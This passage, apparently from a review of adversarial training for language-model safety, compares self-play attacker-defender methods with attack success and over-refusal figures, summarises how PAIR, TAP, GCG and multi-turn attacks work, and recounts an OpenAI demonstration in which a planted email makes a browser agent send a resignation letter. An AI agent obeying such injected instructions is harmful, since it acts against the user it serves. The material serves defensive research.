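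Joint training did better than training against a fixed attacker in four of the five comparisons, although AdvGame's fixed attacker was a weak opponent. MAGIC is the exception, but its fixed-attacker defender also refused more, answering 81.2 per cent of the harmless requests in XSTest, compared with 94.5 per cent after joint training. More refusals may also explain part of Self-RedTeam's advantage, since its jointly trained model answered slightly fewer harmless requests written to look harmful (96.9 against 98.8 per cent). They cannot explain AgentSafeEvo's result, because the defender in its full version also completed more AgentDojo tasks under attack than the one trained against a fixed attacker (66.5 against 61.4 per cent).

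The attacker's skill also affects how well the defender learns. Bullwinkel and colleagues switch between training the attacker and the defender every ten updates. They find that if both start untrained, the defender dominates, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than inventing strong ones, so they train the attacker alone first. (With robots that are hard to stabilise, the adversary has the easier job.) Using a 14-billion-parameter attacker instead of a 7-billion one cut the defender's failure rate on WildJailbreak from 31.7 to 21.2 per cent, but the share of harmless requests it answered there also fell, from 95.6 to 88.8 per cent.

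Their attacker gradually settled on a few ways of framing a request, which may explain why the defender remained weak against an older family of jailbreaks. Two methods for varying its wording did not solve the problem, since an attacker can change its words without changing its strategy. A defender that keeps learning may help. Liu and colleagues found that an attacker facing a fixed defender used one tactic in 86.3 per cent of its attacks, while no tactic exceeded 30 per cent in self-play.

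### New attacks on finished defenders

Researchers exposed KataGo's weaknesses by training new attackers against a frozen version of the program. For language models, the nearest published equivalent is running existing search methods against the finished defender. PAIR and TAP use another language model to revise a prompt repeatedly in response to the defender's answers. GCG uses the defender's gradients to find effective strings of characters, which are often unreadable. Paulus and colleagues report these attack success rates, in per cent, for defenders based on Qwen2.5-7B.

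| Defender | PAIR | TAP | GCG | AdvGame's attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0 | 48.8 | 61.6 | 55.6 |
| Self-RedTeam | 37.2 | 40.3 | 23.4 | 40.9 |
| AdvGame | 7.2 | 10.0 | 25.3 | 11.3 |

AdvGame's defender resists readable attacks far better than the other two. It does worst against GCG, whose strings the attacker could not produce in training.

Wen and colleagues' results are less reassuring. Training with MAGIC lowered the success rate of AutoDAN-Turbo, another automated attack, from 75.0 to 54.7 per cent. It lowered the success rate of X-Teaming, which plans a conversation over several turns and may try ten strategies per request, only from 94.9 to 85.4 per cent. In AgentSafeEvo, the final attacker succeeded in 49.8 per cent of its tasks against the final defender, down from 92.6 per cent against the original model. That attacker had trained alongside the defender,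 so a newly trained one could succeed more often.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company protects the agent in Atlas, its commercial browser, by training an attacker against it with reinforcement learning. Before committing to an attack, the attacker can try a draft on a simulated copy of the agent, read the agent's full reasoning and revise the text. Outsiders can't see that reasoning, so this access is a text version of the "super-powers" that Pinto and colleagues gave their adversary.

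In one demonstration, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent followed the email's instructions and sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive instead. OpenAI trains new versions of the agent on the attacks that currently succeed, and by December 2025 it had released one such version to all Atlas users. The company gives no attack success rates from before or after the update, and thinks it unlikely that anyone will ever fully solve prompt injection.
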